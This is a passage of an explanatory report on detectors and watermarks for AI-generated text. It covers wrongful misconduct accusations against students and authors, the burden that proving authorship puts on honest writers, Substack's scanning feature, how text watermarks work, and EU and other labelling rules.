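In one case, a panel gave an autistic student a zero after comparing a flagged essay with the student's other work. The OIA accepted that the panel had not relied only on the detector, but upheld the complaint because the panel had not properly considered the student's plans and notes and had not shared some of the evidence used in the comparison. When the university reconsidered, it found no misconduct. The detector had flagged another of the student's essays earlier, and the university had cleared the student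 then too. That mistake should have made the panel more cautious about the second flag. Neither this case nor Newby's establishes that detectors are biased against autistic writers, and the research so far has found only a small gap with an obsolete detector.

Another university called an international student to a viva, an oral examination on the submitted work, after a Turnitin flag. The student did badly and received a zero. The OIA upheld the student's complaint because the university had shared none of its evidence beforehand and had asked about the subject but not about how the student had written the assignment. The student also said they could no longer remember the work well because so much time had passed. A viva tests whether someone understands an essay now, which is only indirect evidence of who wrote it months earlier.

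The OIA partly upheld the complaint about Turnitin's reliability for non-native speakers, and an accurate record was decisive. The university said the student had admitted to translating and paraphrasing with AI, but according to the full transcript, the student had said they used Google to find synonyms. A separate finding of collusion stood because the student had received more help from another person than the proofreading policy allowed.

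Even false references are not always conclusive evidence of AI use. The OIA describes a postgraduate who said they had recorded their sources wrongly, and who supplied the correct ones along with earlier versions of the essay. The university still treated the false references as strong evidence of AI. It later admitted that its decision lacked detail and offered to reconsider, which settled the complaint. The Dubai student had a weaker case because some of the rulings he cited did not exist.

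The OIA rejected a complaint from a student who had admitted in a viva to using AI for a dissertation and had not declared it on the submission form. The viva gave the university the student's own admission, which a detector could not have provided.

A University of Michigan student with anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder sued in February 2026 after the university put her on disciplinary probation and assigned her a 1,000-word reflective essay. She argued that instructors could mistake traits of her writing for signs of AI use. Reason reports that on July 28 the judge refused to let her sue under a pseudonym. That decision did not address whether the university had treated her fairly, and the court had not yet ruled on her main claims.

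Wallace (2026) reported on October 2, in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, that a University of Houston-Downtown senior who received an F for supposedly AI-generated work had won an appeal. A student at Toronto Metropolitan University told its student newspaper, The Eyeopener (2026), that her complex language was her own and that nobody should assume it came from AI. Her case was still open in mid-March.

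### How many students face accusations

No country seems to publish a reliable count of students whom universities wrongly accuse of using AI. The most detailed figures for a single university concern Australian Catholic University (ACU). *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) draws on internal documents that recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. ACU called these figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals and that roughly half of its confirmed breaches involved AI.

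These numbers are hard to reconcile. Out of every 100 referrals, 90 would concern AI and 10 would not. If half of the confirmed breaches had nothing to do with AI, there could be at most 20 confirmed breaches, because only 10 referrals were unrelated to AI. Another 25 referrals were dismissed, which leaves at least 55 that ended some other way. Perhaps the university handled many as minor "poor academic practice", or some AI referrals led to findings about another offense. The 90% may also be too high, as the university suggests.

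The dismissals don't show how many accused students were innocent. The university may have dismissed cases against some guilty students for lack of evidence, and some innocent students may have accepted a penalty to end the matter. If the total of 6,000 is right, the university dismissed about 1,500 cases of all kinds, a quarter of the total.

ACU said it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. But Bergin's documents indicate that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone. One paramedic student asked for further evidence and received a copy of the assignment without the highlighting. A nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes is partly why she did not get a graduate job.

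Figures from other sources are even less specific. Noise@UNSW's *UNSW's rising academic misconduct* reports that plagiarism and misconduct cases of every kind rose by 43% at the University of New South Wales in 2024. UWA's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes a survey at two other Australian universities, in which 22 of 771 students (about 3%) said their university had investigated them for misconduct of some kind. In England and Wales, the student ombudsman, the OIA, received 4,234 complaints on all subjects in 2025, according to Advance HE's *Governance News Alert*. The OIA's *Sharing learning from complaints* describes the number of AI misconduct cases as "small but growing".

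AI use is far more common than these accusations. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) cites Turnitin's finding that 53.6% of Australian submissions from October 2025 to April 2026 contained some AI use. That figure depends on Turnitin's own detector. Opening a misconduct case for every such submission would mean investigating more than half of all assignments, including work in which students followed the rules.

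### Universities that switched detectors off

ACU stopped showing staff Turnitin's AI percentage on March 17, 2025. ACU's *Turnitin AI Indicator tool* (2025) called this a pilot and told lecturers to keep reporting suspected cases with suitable evidence. Accusations continued, and in September one student complained online about being accused of using AI to create a patient's heart rate and wondered how else anyone was supposed to write it.

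In the United States, Indiana University's Kelley School of Business does not approve detectors because it considers them "highly unreliable", as Goldbach notes. Montclair State University also advises its faculty not to use them. Emily Isaacs, an administrator there, told Newsday that detectors are right most of the time but that "there's no smoking gun". Isaacs gives the better reason. The best commercial detectors are no longer highly unreliable on ordinary prose, but even an accurate detector can't show a student where a sentence came from.

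Universities differ on whether to adopt AI detectors. A software vendor surveyed 96 Australian education organizations in 2026 and found that 42.7% were introducing detection tools, according to The Educator's *43.8% of education providers expect AI integrity issues to worsen*.

Yadav (2026) reports in *AI detectors incorrectly flag essays of non-native English speakers* that India's Chief Justice, Surya Kant, told law teachers on November 21, 2026, that no student should be found guilty "on the word of a machine alone". Kant cited the 2023 Stanford figure for non-native writers, which does not describe current commercial products. His principle doesn't depend on that figure, because a student can't meaningfully challenge a number that nobody can explain, even if the number is usually right. The speech was not a court ruling and does not bind universities. Kant also opposed a complete ban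 on AI in legal education and wanted students to explain their written work orally.

English research from the same month focused more on undetected cheating. The Office for Students and Advance HE, a charity that works with universities, gathered the views of 244 staff and 91 students from at least 127 institutions. Goldbach quotes their conclusion that many unsupervised assessments "can be completed to a high standard using AI tools" with little engagement from students. They also found that students could frequently use AI in ways that nobody can reliably detect. The research collected opinions and did not test detectors, so it can't establish how much AI text the best products miss. It does suggest that universities will have to supervise more work to know what their students can do, whether or not they use detectors.

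### A flag as a reason to ask

The best argument for keeping detectors is that lecturers will suspect students with or without them. A detector applies one threshold to every essay and doesn't take into account the student's accent, school or previous marks. Its errors may still affect some groups more than others, but a university can measure them on old essays and choose a better product. It can't easily measure or correct the private expectations of several hundred lecturers. A doubtful lecturer might also drop the matter after seeing a clean result from a good detector.

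A flag can also lead an institution to evidence it would otherwise have missed. In October 2026, the provost of Dartmouth College resigned after a detector flagged his writing. *Dartmouth provost resigns after AI detector flags his writing* (Williams, 2026) reports that a faculty committee found he had used AI to alter the writing meaningfully and had not been forthcoming about it. The OIA and Turnitin recommend roughly this approach, in which a flag is a reason to investigate and people make the judgment.

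Under this arrangement, a lecturer who has seen a high score may go looking for reasons to believe it. A university could reduce this risk by having someone who hasn't seen the score assess the student's explanation and notes. It could also rule that if the inquiry finds no other evidence, the flag won't count against the student in any later case.

James Brusseau, a philosopher at Pace University, told Newsday that how many false flags a university can tolerate depends on what happens to the students who are flagged. He expects honest students to do well if they only have to redo the assignment under a professor's supervision. A student who writes slowly and depends on tutors may not, so the university would have to allow enough time and the usual support. Newby offered to rewrite his essay when Adelphi first accused him.

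## What honest writers pay to prove authorship

A writer who has kept every draft can answer a false accusation more easily than one who kept saving over the same file. But writers have to start keeping drafts before they know whether anyone will ask for them, so detectors and suspicious readers create work for many honest people whose writing is never flagged.

### Costs that come before any accusation

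Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) advises authors to save everything that goes into a work, from notes to edits, but says this might not clear them. One writer in a discussion on Niumata's newsletter already does more, and lists a handwritten timesheet, a spreadsheet and binders of drafts. In *Are Agents Running Your Work Through Pangram?* (2026), the literary agent McKean thinks such effort is unnecessary because anyone who writes on a computer already has time stamps and a version history.

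Writers can also run their own text through a detector first, but the result may alarm them needlessly. Tech Trenches, a technology blog, describes a test by the writer Ida-Emilia Kaukonen, whose own prose scored 79% AI on a detector she didn't name. When she added machine-written text, the score fell to 54%. *The $2.5 Million Question*, by Niumata, reports that Kathleen Schmidt, who comments on the book trade, got 80% from Pangram for a newsletter she says she wrote entirely herself. Nobody can verify these anecdotes, and they seem inconsistent with Pangram's very low error rates in independent audits. Still, a single result like this could lead an honest writer to rework a finished piece.

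Rules against AI can also deprive people of help with grammar. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* reports that The Washington Post requires guest writers to confirm that a submission was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software". Taken literally, that would exclude a spelling checker. McKean accepts ordinary spelling and grammar checks but counts AI translation as using AI to write a book, and advises against letting Grammarly rewrite sentences. The Tech Trenches writer, whose third language is English, has used Grammarly since December 2021 to fix grammar and sentence structure. People who once called this editing may now call it AI assistance. A fluent native speaker could give up the tool with little difficulty, but someone writing in a third language would have to pay an editor or publish more mistakes.

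Other writers change their prose, as the Trinidadian schoolgirl reportedly did when she added mistakes. Kaukonen gave up em dashes and resents the idea of damaging her voice further to avoid looking like a machine. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* offers writers tips after describing Reddit users accused of posting AI text.

Whether these changes help depends on who or what is judging the writing. Removing dashes may satisfy a reader who looks for them, but according to Tech Trenches such visible habits are a tiny part of what Pangram measures. Plainer words could make a detector that measures predictability more likely to flag the text, as happened in the 2023 experiment when ChatGPT simplified the American schoolchildren's essays. Deliberate mistakes raise perplexity, so they might make that kind of detector less likely to flag the text, but a teacher will still mark them as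 mistakes.

Legal fees can far exceed these costs. EdScoop's *Student accused of AI plagiarism wins lawsuit against Adelphi University* notes that Newby's family reportedly spent more than $100,000 to overturn a finding whose penalty was a workshop. Most families could not have afforded that and would have had to accept the finding.

### What each kind of proof can show

Version history shows what a document contained at different times. Goldbach, whose company sells tools for documenting the writing process, describes an argument that fails in the fourth draft before the student rebuilds it. He claims that a paraphrasing tool can't fake such a record because it produces only a finished text. But a determined cheat could ask a language model for a clumsy first draft and then a series of revisions. That takes extra work, though, and many cheats will just paste in 2,000 finished words.

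Honest writers leave a similar record when they type a clean copy of a handwritten draft or paste in text from a notes app. A notebook can provide the missing evidence if the person judging the case is willing to read it, though its pages aren't automatically dated. Sharing a full history may also expose private information, such as abandoned opinions, comments from friends and the hours the writer was awake.

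File metadata can count against a writer without showing what the writer did. In October 2026, the Canadian publisher Boréal dropped the Quebec novelist Thélyson Orélien after an outside analysis found AI-related markers in the metadata of some files. *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026), from Entangled Text, which sells AI writing software, reports that Boréal still could not establish exactly how he had used AI. Orélien, who also faced separate plagiarism claims, had already given up compiling evidence that he wrote the book without AI, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026). In principle, a marker could come from a tool that wrote a chapter or one that corrected its punctuation, so an investigator would need to know which program left it and why.

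Keystroke recording logs each key press, pause and deletion. Someone who types steadily from the first word to the last with hardly a correction is probably copying. The log can't show whether the source is a chatbot or the writer's own handwritten draft, and it may not show who is typing. People who dictate or use assistive software may produce unusual logs without cheating. Keystroke logs also intrude on privacy more than saved drafts do, because they preserve sentences that the writer deleted within seconds. A program that records the whole computer could capture private messages too.

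Some classroom software also turns the record of a pupil's writing process into a score. In *How do I use AI Detection?*, Burnette recommends that teachers who use the writing program Writable combine its detection report with draft histories and "authorship scores". Before a school uses any such score against a pupil, it should find out how often the score misjudges honest work, including work typed up from paper.

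An oral defence tests whether the writer can explain the work. An examiner learns more about authorship by asking what the student cut, or why one section comes before another, than by asking only about the subject. But a cheat can study an essay before the meeting, and an honest student may have forgotten it after several months, as one student told the OIA.

Goldbach rightly objects that oral exams favor people who think quickly and speak comfortably over those who think slowly and write well. A second-language student who spent an hour finding the right words for a paragraph may have only seconds to find them in the exam. An oral exam collects less data than a keystroke log, but students who stammer or have severe anxiety may have to disclose this to be assessed fairly.

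### When a check is worth its cost

An honest writer's expected cost has two parts:

expected cost = cost of keeping proof + false positive rate × harm of a flag

Keeping proof makes sense if it reduces the expected harm of a flag by enough to justify the effort. In this invented example, saving drafts and notes takes a student five minutes per essay. A false flag leads to 100 hours of meetings and worry without the drafts and 20 hours with them. The table gives the expected time lost per essay.

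| False positive rate | Without proof | With proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 0.1% | 6 minutes | 6.2 minutes |

At a false positive rate of 1%, keeping drafts is clearly sensible. At 0.1%, the effort slightly outweighs the benefit. A detector with fewer false positives can therefore spare honest students work as well as accusations, but only if universities don't demand the drafts anyway. Jisc's imagined university receives 480,000 pieces of work a year, so spending five minutes keeping records for each would take 40,000 hours. Nearly all of those hours would fall to students whom the detector never flags.

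A check separates honest writers from dishonest ones only if passing it takes more effort for the dishonest ones. Suppose a student who had AI write an essay needs three hours to retype it with fake revisions, or five hours to study it for an oral defence. These figures and the ones below are invented.

| Student | Hours to pass a version-history check | Hours to pass an oral defence |
|---|---|---|
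| Honest, types and speaks easily | 0.1 | 1 |
| Honest, drafts on paper | 4 | 1 |
| Honest, speaks haltingly | 0.1 | 8 |
| Had AI write the essay | 3 | 5 |

Each check takes one of the honest students longer than it takes the cheat. If the university lets students choose which check to take, no honest student needs more than an hour, while the cheat still needs at least three. Offering a choice is therefore fairer than requiring the same proof from everyone, and in this example it doesn't make cheating easier.

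The time it takes to forge a writing history won't necessarily deter anyone. If writing the essay takes 20 hours, spending three on a forgery still saves time. And if an AI agent could create a convincing history in a few minutes, passing the check would take the cheat less time than it takes a student who drafts on paper.

Some cheats can get past a detector with little effort. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports Epoch AI's finding that, after models received five samples of a scientific author's work, Pangram missed 25% of the passages they wrote in that style. Collecting five samples takes much less time than keeping a record of how an honest dissertation was written.

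### Authors and critics under suspicion

Publishing has no equivalent of a university's misconduct panel. McKean would reject a manuscript that seemed AI-written, and doesn't think an agent has to prove anything. That is reasonable for an agent with hundreds of submissions to read, but an honest author might never learn why the agent turned the book down.

Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry in Dallas, had much more to lose. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) recounts that his debut crime novel attracted 14 bidders and a two-book deal reportedly worth $2.4 million. In late July 2026, his agents withdrew the novel. Falade said the story and its voice were his own, and that he had time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages to show how the book developed. *In July, Publishing Deals Took a Walk on The Dark Side* (Gillespie, 2026) quotes an editor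 who bid for the book and noticed only the usual flaws of a first novel.

According to People of Color in Tech (2026), the agents told publishers they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved" and indicated that parts of Falade's account had changed. An inconsistent account can be a good reason for doubt, but outsiders can't judge how serious the changes were without knowing what they were. It has not been established whether he used AI.

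In November, another first novelist, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, lost her agent and had every deal suspended, although she could supply 11 drafts and a notebook of plans for *Wild Horse Country*. Her agent, Sara O'Keefe, explained the decision in a letter that Schmidt reproduced. O'Keefe had asked her about AI before taking her on and had run parts of the book through Grammarly's and Winston's detectors, which both classified it as human-written. Then a British publisher got a Pangram result that suggested AI generation. O'Keefe wrote that she had heard of the concerns at nine that morning, and she had already dropped O'Connor Mertens and suspended the deals when she sent the letter.

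Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) reports that these included a two-book deal in Germany and offers in the Netherlands and Italy, and that the author is taking legal advice. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026) reports that she denies using AI to write the book and says her drafts, handwritten notes and research prove she didn't.

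O'Keefe was right to take the flag seriously. Pangram has done much better in audits than many other detectors, so two clean results from other products don't cancel it out. But the letter doesn't say how much of the novel Pangram flagged. It also mentions that O'Connor Mertens used Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting, which might have changed enough of the wording to affect the result. O'Keefe could have run the 11 drafts through Pangram and, if it flagged only the last, looked at what had changed since the earlier ones. That might have taken a week, a short delay given what the author stood to lose.

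The cost model applies only if someone examines the proof and gives it some weight. If nobody does, the writer bears the burden of keeping it and still suffers the full harm of the flag.

In Alex Preston's case, the accusation was correct. He reviewed Jean-Baptiste Andrea's novel *Watching Over Her* for The New York Times in January 2026, and a reader noticed that the review resembled an earlier one by Christobel Kent in The Guardian. Kavanagh (2026) explains in *A New York Times critic used AI to write his review* that it contained phrases and whole paragraphs from Kent's piece. Preston admitted using AI and apologized, and the Times stopped working with him.

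Anyone could put the two reviews side by side, so the reader did not have to guess from Preston's style. The problems in Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* were also checkable. Northeastern University reports that Rosenbaum acknowledged using ChatGPT and Claude in his research, writing and editing after readers found citations and quotations that appeared to be fabricated. An honest writer can answer evidence like this by producing the real source, without handing over years of drafts.

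### Substack's scan button

On July 21, 2026, the newsletter platform Substack began letting readers check whether writing on the site was AI-generated. McPhee's *Substack promotes human content with ‘scan for AI’ feature* (2026) explains that readers using the web version select "scan for AI text" from a post's menu. Pangram then estimates what percentage of the text is AI-generated. The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’* adds that the scan covers posts, comments and other messages of more than 100 words published since the launch, and that only the person who requests the result sees it. Axios' *Substack bets readers want to pay for content written by humans* (2026) describes the feature as a bet that subscribers and sponsors will pay for verifiably human work.

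Tech Trenches explains that Pangram judges segments of roughly 150 to 350 words as whole units, so if a model wrote 50 words of a 200-word note, the detector might label all 200 as AI. A score of 54% therefore doesn't mean that a machine wrote 54% of the words. The writer Freddie deBoer found that a 300-word section of one of his old essays scored 100% AI, while the full 5,000-word essay scored 100% human.

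Writers can report a scan that seems wrong, and according to a Substack spokesperson cited in 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’*, they can remove such scans from their own work. They can also scan a draft before publishing it, or add a "How I make this" statement that readers see with the result. In one statement that Substack published, a writer explains that English is not their first language and that AI edits the prose but never supplies the substance, a distinction that a percentage can't convey.

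The other option is to disable scanning. At first, writers had to scan a post before they could do this, but Substack removed that step within days of the launch after complaints. haverin, in *This is the Line*, objects that writers still have to disable scanning for each post because there is no setting for a whole newsletter. Tech Trenches points out that readers who try to scan such a post see a notice that detection is unavailable. Some may take the notice as an admission of AI use, although honest writers can disable scanning as easily as dishonest ones.

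Statements have the same weakness, since a false one takes no longer to write than a true one. When the EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, relied on disclosure, some people posted largely AI-generated text and claimed to have edited it substantially. Others added unnecessary disclosures when they had used no AI or had used it only for research. In July 2026, the forum began testing automatic labels based on Pangram scores.

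Scanning drafts also helps both honest writers, who get a warning before readers see the post, and dishonest ones, who can keep rewriting until the score falls. The researcher Mor Naaman, quoted in The Next Web, expects writers to respond to readers' scans this way.

Pangram estimates its false positive rate at about one in 10,000. At that rate, a writer who publishes 150 texts a year that are long enough for the detector has about a 1.5% chance of at least one false flag, if errors are independent and someone scans every text. With a larger audience, more people can see an error, but the number of errors doesn't increase, because the same detector should give the same text the same score each time.

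Suspicion of AI use could hurt a writer even if nobody makes a public accusation. Tech Trenches describes an experiment by Haoran Chu and colleagues in which 644 Americans read invented college applications. When participants thought an applicant had used AI, they rated that person less competent and less moral. They were also more likely to suspect international students.

The one-in-10,000 rate is less certain for short posts by second-language writers. Tech Trenches cites a study from Vrije Universiteit Brussel in which Pangram flagged none of 40 academic papers by such writers. But each paper had at least 4,000 words, which gives a detector far more evidence than a 150-word comment does. And 40 clean results rule out only false positive rates above about 7%.

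Contesting a score also raises a privacy problem. Smiley's *Why I won't be using Pangram AI scoring* points out that every scan gives Pangram the text, and that reporting an error gives it more data. Substack states that neither it nor Pangram uses writers' content from these features to train generative AI models. Pangram's detector is a classifier rather than a generative model, so that promise doesn't clearly prevent Pangram from using the text to improve the detector.

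## Watermarks and labels that mark AI text at its source

An AI provider can mark text while its model is generating it, so that nobody has to infer the text's origin from its style. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words that is too faint for a reader to notice but that a matching test can detect. A provenance record is a signed note attached to a file. Both can still cause trouble for honest writers, though rarely because their writing is good.

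### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a method that is fairly easy to follow. Before the model produces each word (strictly, each token), its software does the following:

1. It puts the previous word through a formula that turns it into a random-looking number.
2. It uses that number to divide the model's whole vocabulary, often 50,000 tokens or more, into a "green" list and a "red" list.
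3. It adds a fixed bonus to the model's score for every green word.
4. It draws the next word in the usual way, using the adjusted scores.

The lists change with every word, so "grey" might be green after "and" but red after "cold". The bonus makes a difference only where several words are plausible. After "Barack", "Obama" is so much more likely than any other word that the model will use it whichever list it is on.

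The detector doesn't need the model or the prompt. It recreates the lists from the text, counts the green words and calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of words or word pieces, G is how many of them are green, and γ is the share expected to be green by chance. The result, z, is the number of standard deviations G lies above the count expected by chance.

In a 200-word text with lists of equal size (γ = 0.5), someone who doesn't know the lists would use about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the text contains 128 green words, z is 28 / 7.1, or about 4. A score that high would occur by chance about 4 times in 100,000.

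Watermarked text usually scores much higher. In one of the tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 200-token passages from a small open model averaged 159.5 green tokens, which gives a z of about 8.4. With the threshold at 4, the detector caught 98.4% of them and flagged none of the roughly 500 human passages. That sample is far too small to confirm a false positive rate of a few in 100,000. The rate comes from a calculation that assumes the lists are unrelated to how people write.

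Most human prose should contain about half green words, whether the writer is a novelist or a first-year student working in a third language. A learner who keeps to common words gets a more suspicious score from a perplexity detector, but shouldn't from a watermark detector, because common words are no more likely to be green than rare ones. Proofreading by a human editor shouldn't raise or lower the watermark score, because the replacement words are just as likely to be green.

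### Repetition, quotation and stock phrases

The assumption fails when a writer repeats the same words. A given pair of words always gets the same color, so if "station" is green after "base", it is green every time. A patent drafter who uses "base station" 20 times in 200 words would then have 20 guaranteed green words. The chance of exceeding a z of 4 would rise from about 3 in 100,000 to about 3 in 1,000. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each pair only once, which largely solves the problem. Without that correction, the test would penalize drafters for the consistency that patent law requires, and learners for their small vocabularies.

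Counting each pair once per document doesn't help with a standard clause that appears once in each of a thousand contracts. If the clause contains unusually many green words, it raises the score of all thousand contracts. A provider could look for such clauses by running its detector on a large archive of documents people wrote before the watermark existed.

Quotation causes a different error. If a journalist quotes 300 words of a chatbot's watermarked answer, the detector would correctly identify the watermark but wrongly attribute the journalist's article to AI.

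When text is highly predictable, watermark errors are mostly failures to detect AI output. In one published example, the model continued a sports report by reproducing the human original almost word for word, and the output went undetected with a z-score of −1.13. The Declaration of Independence, which perplexity detectors have flagged, should pass a watermark test as human writing, but so should a copy that a chatbot recites from memory.

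Someone who knew the lists could also forge a watermark to incriminate an honest writer, by swapping enough red words for green ones in the writer's essay. Kirchenbauer and colleagues explain that an attacker could partly reconstruct simple lists by studying a lot of watermarked output. As defenses, they suggest a secret key and lists that depend on several earlier words. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) showed that outsiders can tell from a model's answers that it uses a watermark. Forging it would take much more, but a tribunal shouldn't treat even a very high score as proof that nobody interfered with the text.

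### SynthID-Text

The green-list bonus slightly changes how likely the model is to choose each word. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text avoids this on average by holding a tournament between words the model was already likely to use. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) describes the procedure, in which the model draws a set of candidates from its normal probabilities. A secret key and the preceding words give each candidate a random-looking value. The candidates then compete in pairs, and the one with the higher value wins.

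One round shows the effect. Suppose that "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and that the key gives each word a value of 0 or 1. The model draws two candidates, which may be the same word. If only "grey" has a 1, it wins three times in four, losing only when both draws produce "overcast". In the next sentence the values may be reversed. Over many sentences the two words remain equally common, but the average value of the chosen words is 0.625 instead of 0.5. If the model is certain of the next word, both candidates are identical and the tournament adds no watermark.

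The default settings use 30 rounds. In principle, this means starting with about a billion candidates for each word, but software can calculate the outcome without drawing them all. The detector averages the values across the text. For unmarked writing, this average follows a bell curve around its chance level, so the detector can calculate how often unmarked text would score as high as the text being tested.

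Published results suggest that watermarking does not reduce the quality of AI text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Google DeepMind served a watermarking model to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Critics still argued in August 2026 that watermarks must make AI writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on the subject, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

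Paraphrasing or summarizing watermarked text can make the watermark harder to detect, even when the meaning stays the same. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) found this using text generated by one of Google's open models.

### Who watermarks text in late 2026

Google was the first to use a text watermark on a large public service when it added SynthID-Text to the web and app versions of Gemini in 2024. It has since made the code open source. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* found no trace of the watermark in the version of Gemini 1.5 Flash that programmers used, which matched what Google had announced.

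Anthropic uses a version of the same method. By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 Claude models with text watermarks, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. The company applies the watermarks worldwide. On some older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a programmer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

OpenAI has been more cautious. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that on October 5 the company announced a watermark called textGrain, which would reach eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU over the coming weeks. Programmers anywhere can switch it on for selected models. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

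Its test results support that description. On psychology texts, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics, which leaves less freedom in wording. As Rijo's title states, detection drops to 17% after 25% of the words change. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had calculated that a 1,000-token text entirely of green words would still reach a z of about 6.3 after an expert attacker changed 200 tokens, but they assumed a much stronger watermark than a company would want in ordinary prose.

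OpenAI measured these detection rates with a target false positive rate of 1%, rather than a few in 100,000. If a university used that setting, the test would wrongly flag more honest essays than the best style-based detectors did in independent audits. Still, a watermark with a well-designed key should produce false flags almost at random, so the chance of it wrongly flagging two different essays by the same honest student would be 1 in 10,000. A detector that judges style might wrongly flag both essays for the same reason.

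Each company's test detects only that company's watermark, so a negative result from Anthropic's test doesn't rule out that Gemini wrote the essay. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can skip the watermarking step.

### An honest draft with a genuine mark

In the hardest cases, the detector correctly finds a watermark in honest work. For example, a researcher writes a paper in Vietnamese and asks Claude to translate it. Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries a watermark, although the research and argument are the researcher's own. Anthropic acknowledges that its test can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

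Proofreading should leave a much weaker watermark, because nearly all the words are still the writer's. The next table uses the green-list formula to estimate roughly how much weaker, for a text of 400 words, if the model chooses green words 80% of the time, about the rate in the test above.

| Words the model chose | Example | Expected z | Flagged at a threshold of z = 4 | Flagged at a threshold with 1% false positives |
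|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unaided writing | 0 | 0.003% | 1% |
| 10% | Corrected grammar | 1.2 | 0.2% | 13% |
| 50% | Heavy rewriting | 6 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 100% | Translation | 12 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The threshold hardly matters for the translated paper but makes a great difference to the writer who only had grammar corrected. At the looser setting, about one such text in eight would be flagged. (Commercial watermarks work differently, so the exact figures won't carry over.)

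Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that communications teams could add an AI signature to human-drafted press releases by having Claude clean up, translate or format them. The risk is real for translation, but the warning is probably too strong for light cleanup unless the text is long or the detection threshold is low.

In August 2024, OpenAI confirmed that it had an unreleased watermark detector. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes the company's warning that a watermark could stigmatize second-language writers' use of AI to improve their English. The Decoder (2024) adds that OpenAI considered the detector "trivial" to bypass, for instance by having another model rewrite the text. The detector would therefore catch an honest second-language writer more easily than a cheat who disguises the text.

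A watermark test can't distinguish permitted from prohibited uses of AI, because both leave the same mark. An institution that allows AI translation would have to ask for the original-language draft before drawing any conclusion from a positive result.

### Signed records and missing marks

A provenance record identifies where a file came from and which program processed it. The usual standard is C2PA, which camera makers also use. The program calculates a short digital fingerprint of the content and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and if someone has altered the content since, the fingerprint no longer matches. The check doesn't analyze the writing, so a false positive based on style is practically impossible.

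When Claude processes a supported file, it attaches a record that Claude was involved, whether it created the contents or only converted the format, so the record does not identify the author. Plain text in an email or a web form has nowhere to store a record, and copying paragraphs out of a signed document leaves the record behind. Re-saving the document or taking a screenshot of it can also remove the record.

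A missing record or watermark is therefore very weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Suppose that 10% of essays are AI-generated and that, after some editing, a test finds only 17% of the marks. An essay with no detected mark still has about an 8.4% chance of being AI-generated. A missing mark is equally weak evidence that AI wrote the text, because human writing carries no mark by default. An honest author has no signed record to show and shouldn't need one.

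The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) also discusses logging, in which the provider stores what its model generates and searches those records for a match. A match would give an accused student an original to compare with the essay, which a style-based flag can't provide. Companies would also keep a searchable archive of what people asked their models to write.

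### What the labeling rules require

The rules in Europe, California and China give the decision to different people and accept different evidence.

| Rule | Who decides | On what evidence | How a wrongly labeled person can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, marking by providers | The AI provider adds the mark, and whoever runs the test interprets it | Watermark or signed record | Report a faulty detector to the provider or a national authority |
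| EU, labels on published text | The organization that publishes the text | Its own knowledge of how it used AI | Ask the publisher to correct the label |
| California | The AI provider adds the mark | Hidden data in images, video and audio | Send feedback on the provider's detection tool |
| China | The online platform | Metadata, the user's declaration or detected traces | Complain to the platform |

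Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to ensure that output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". It exempts systems to the extent that they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. That exemption should cover a simple grammar checker, but providers may find it easier to mark everything.

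The duty has applied since August 2, 2026, and older systems had until December 2 to comply. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published on June 10, explains how providers can comply. Signing it is voluntary, according to the European Commission's web page on the code, and Anthropic counts about 190 signatories. The code requires a watermark in plain text longer than 200 tokens. Files that can hold metadata also need a signed record. The code treats detection without a mark, the method Pangram and GPTZero use, as optional and not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements.

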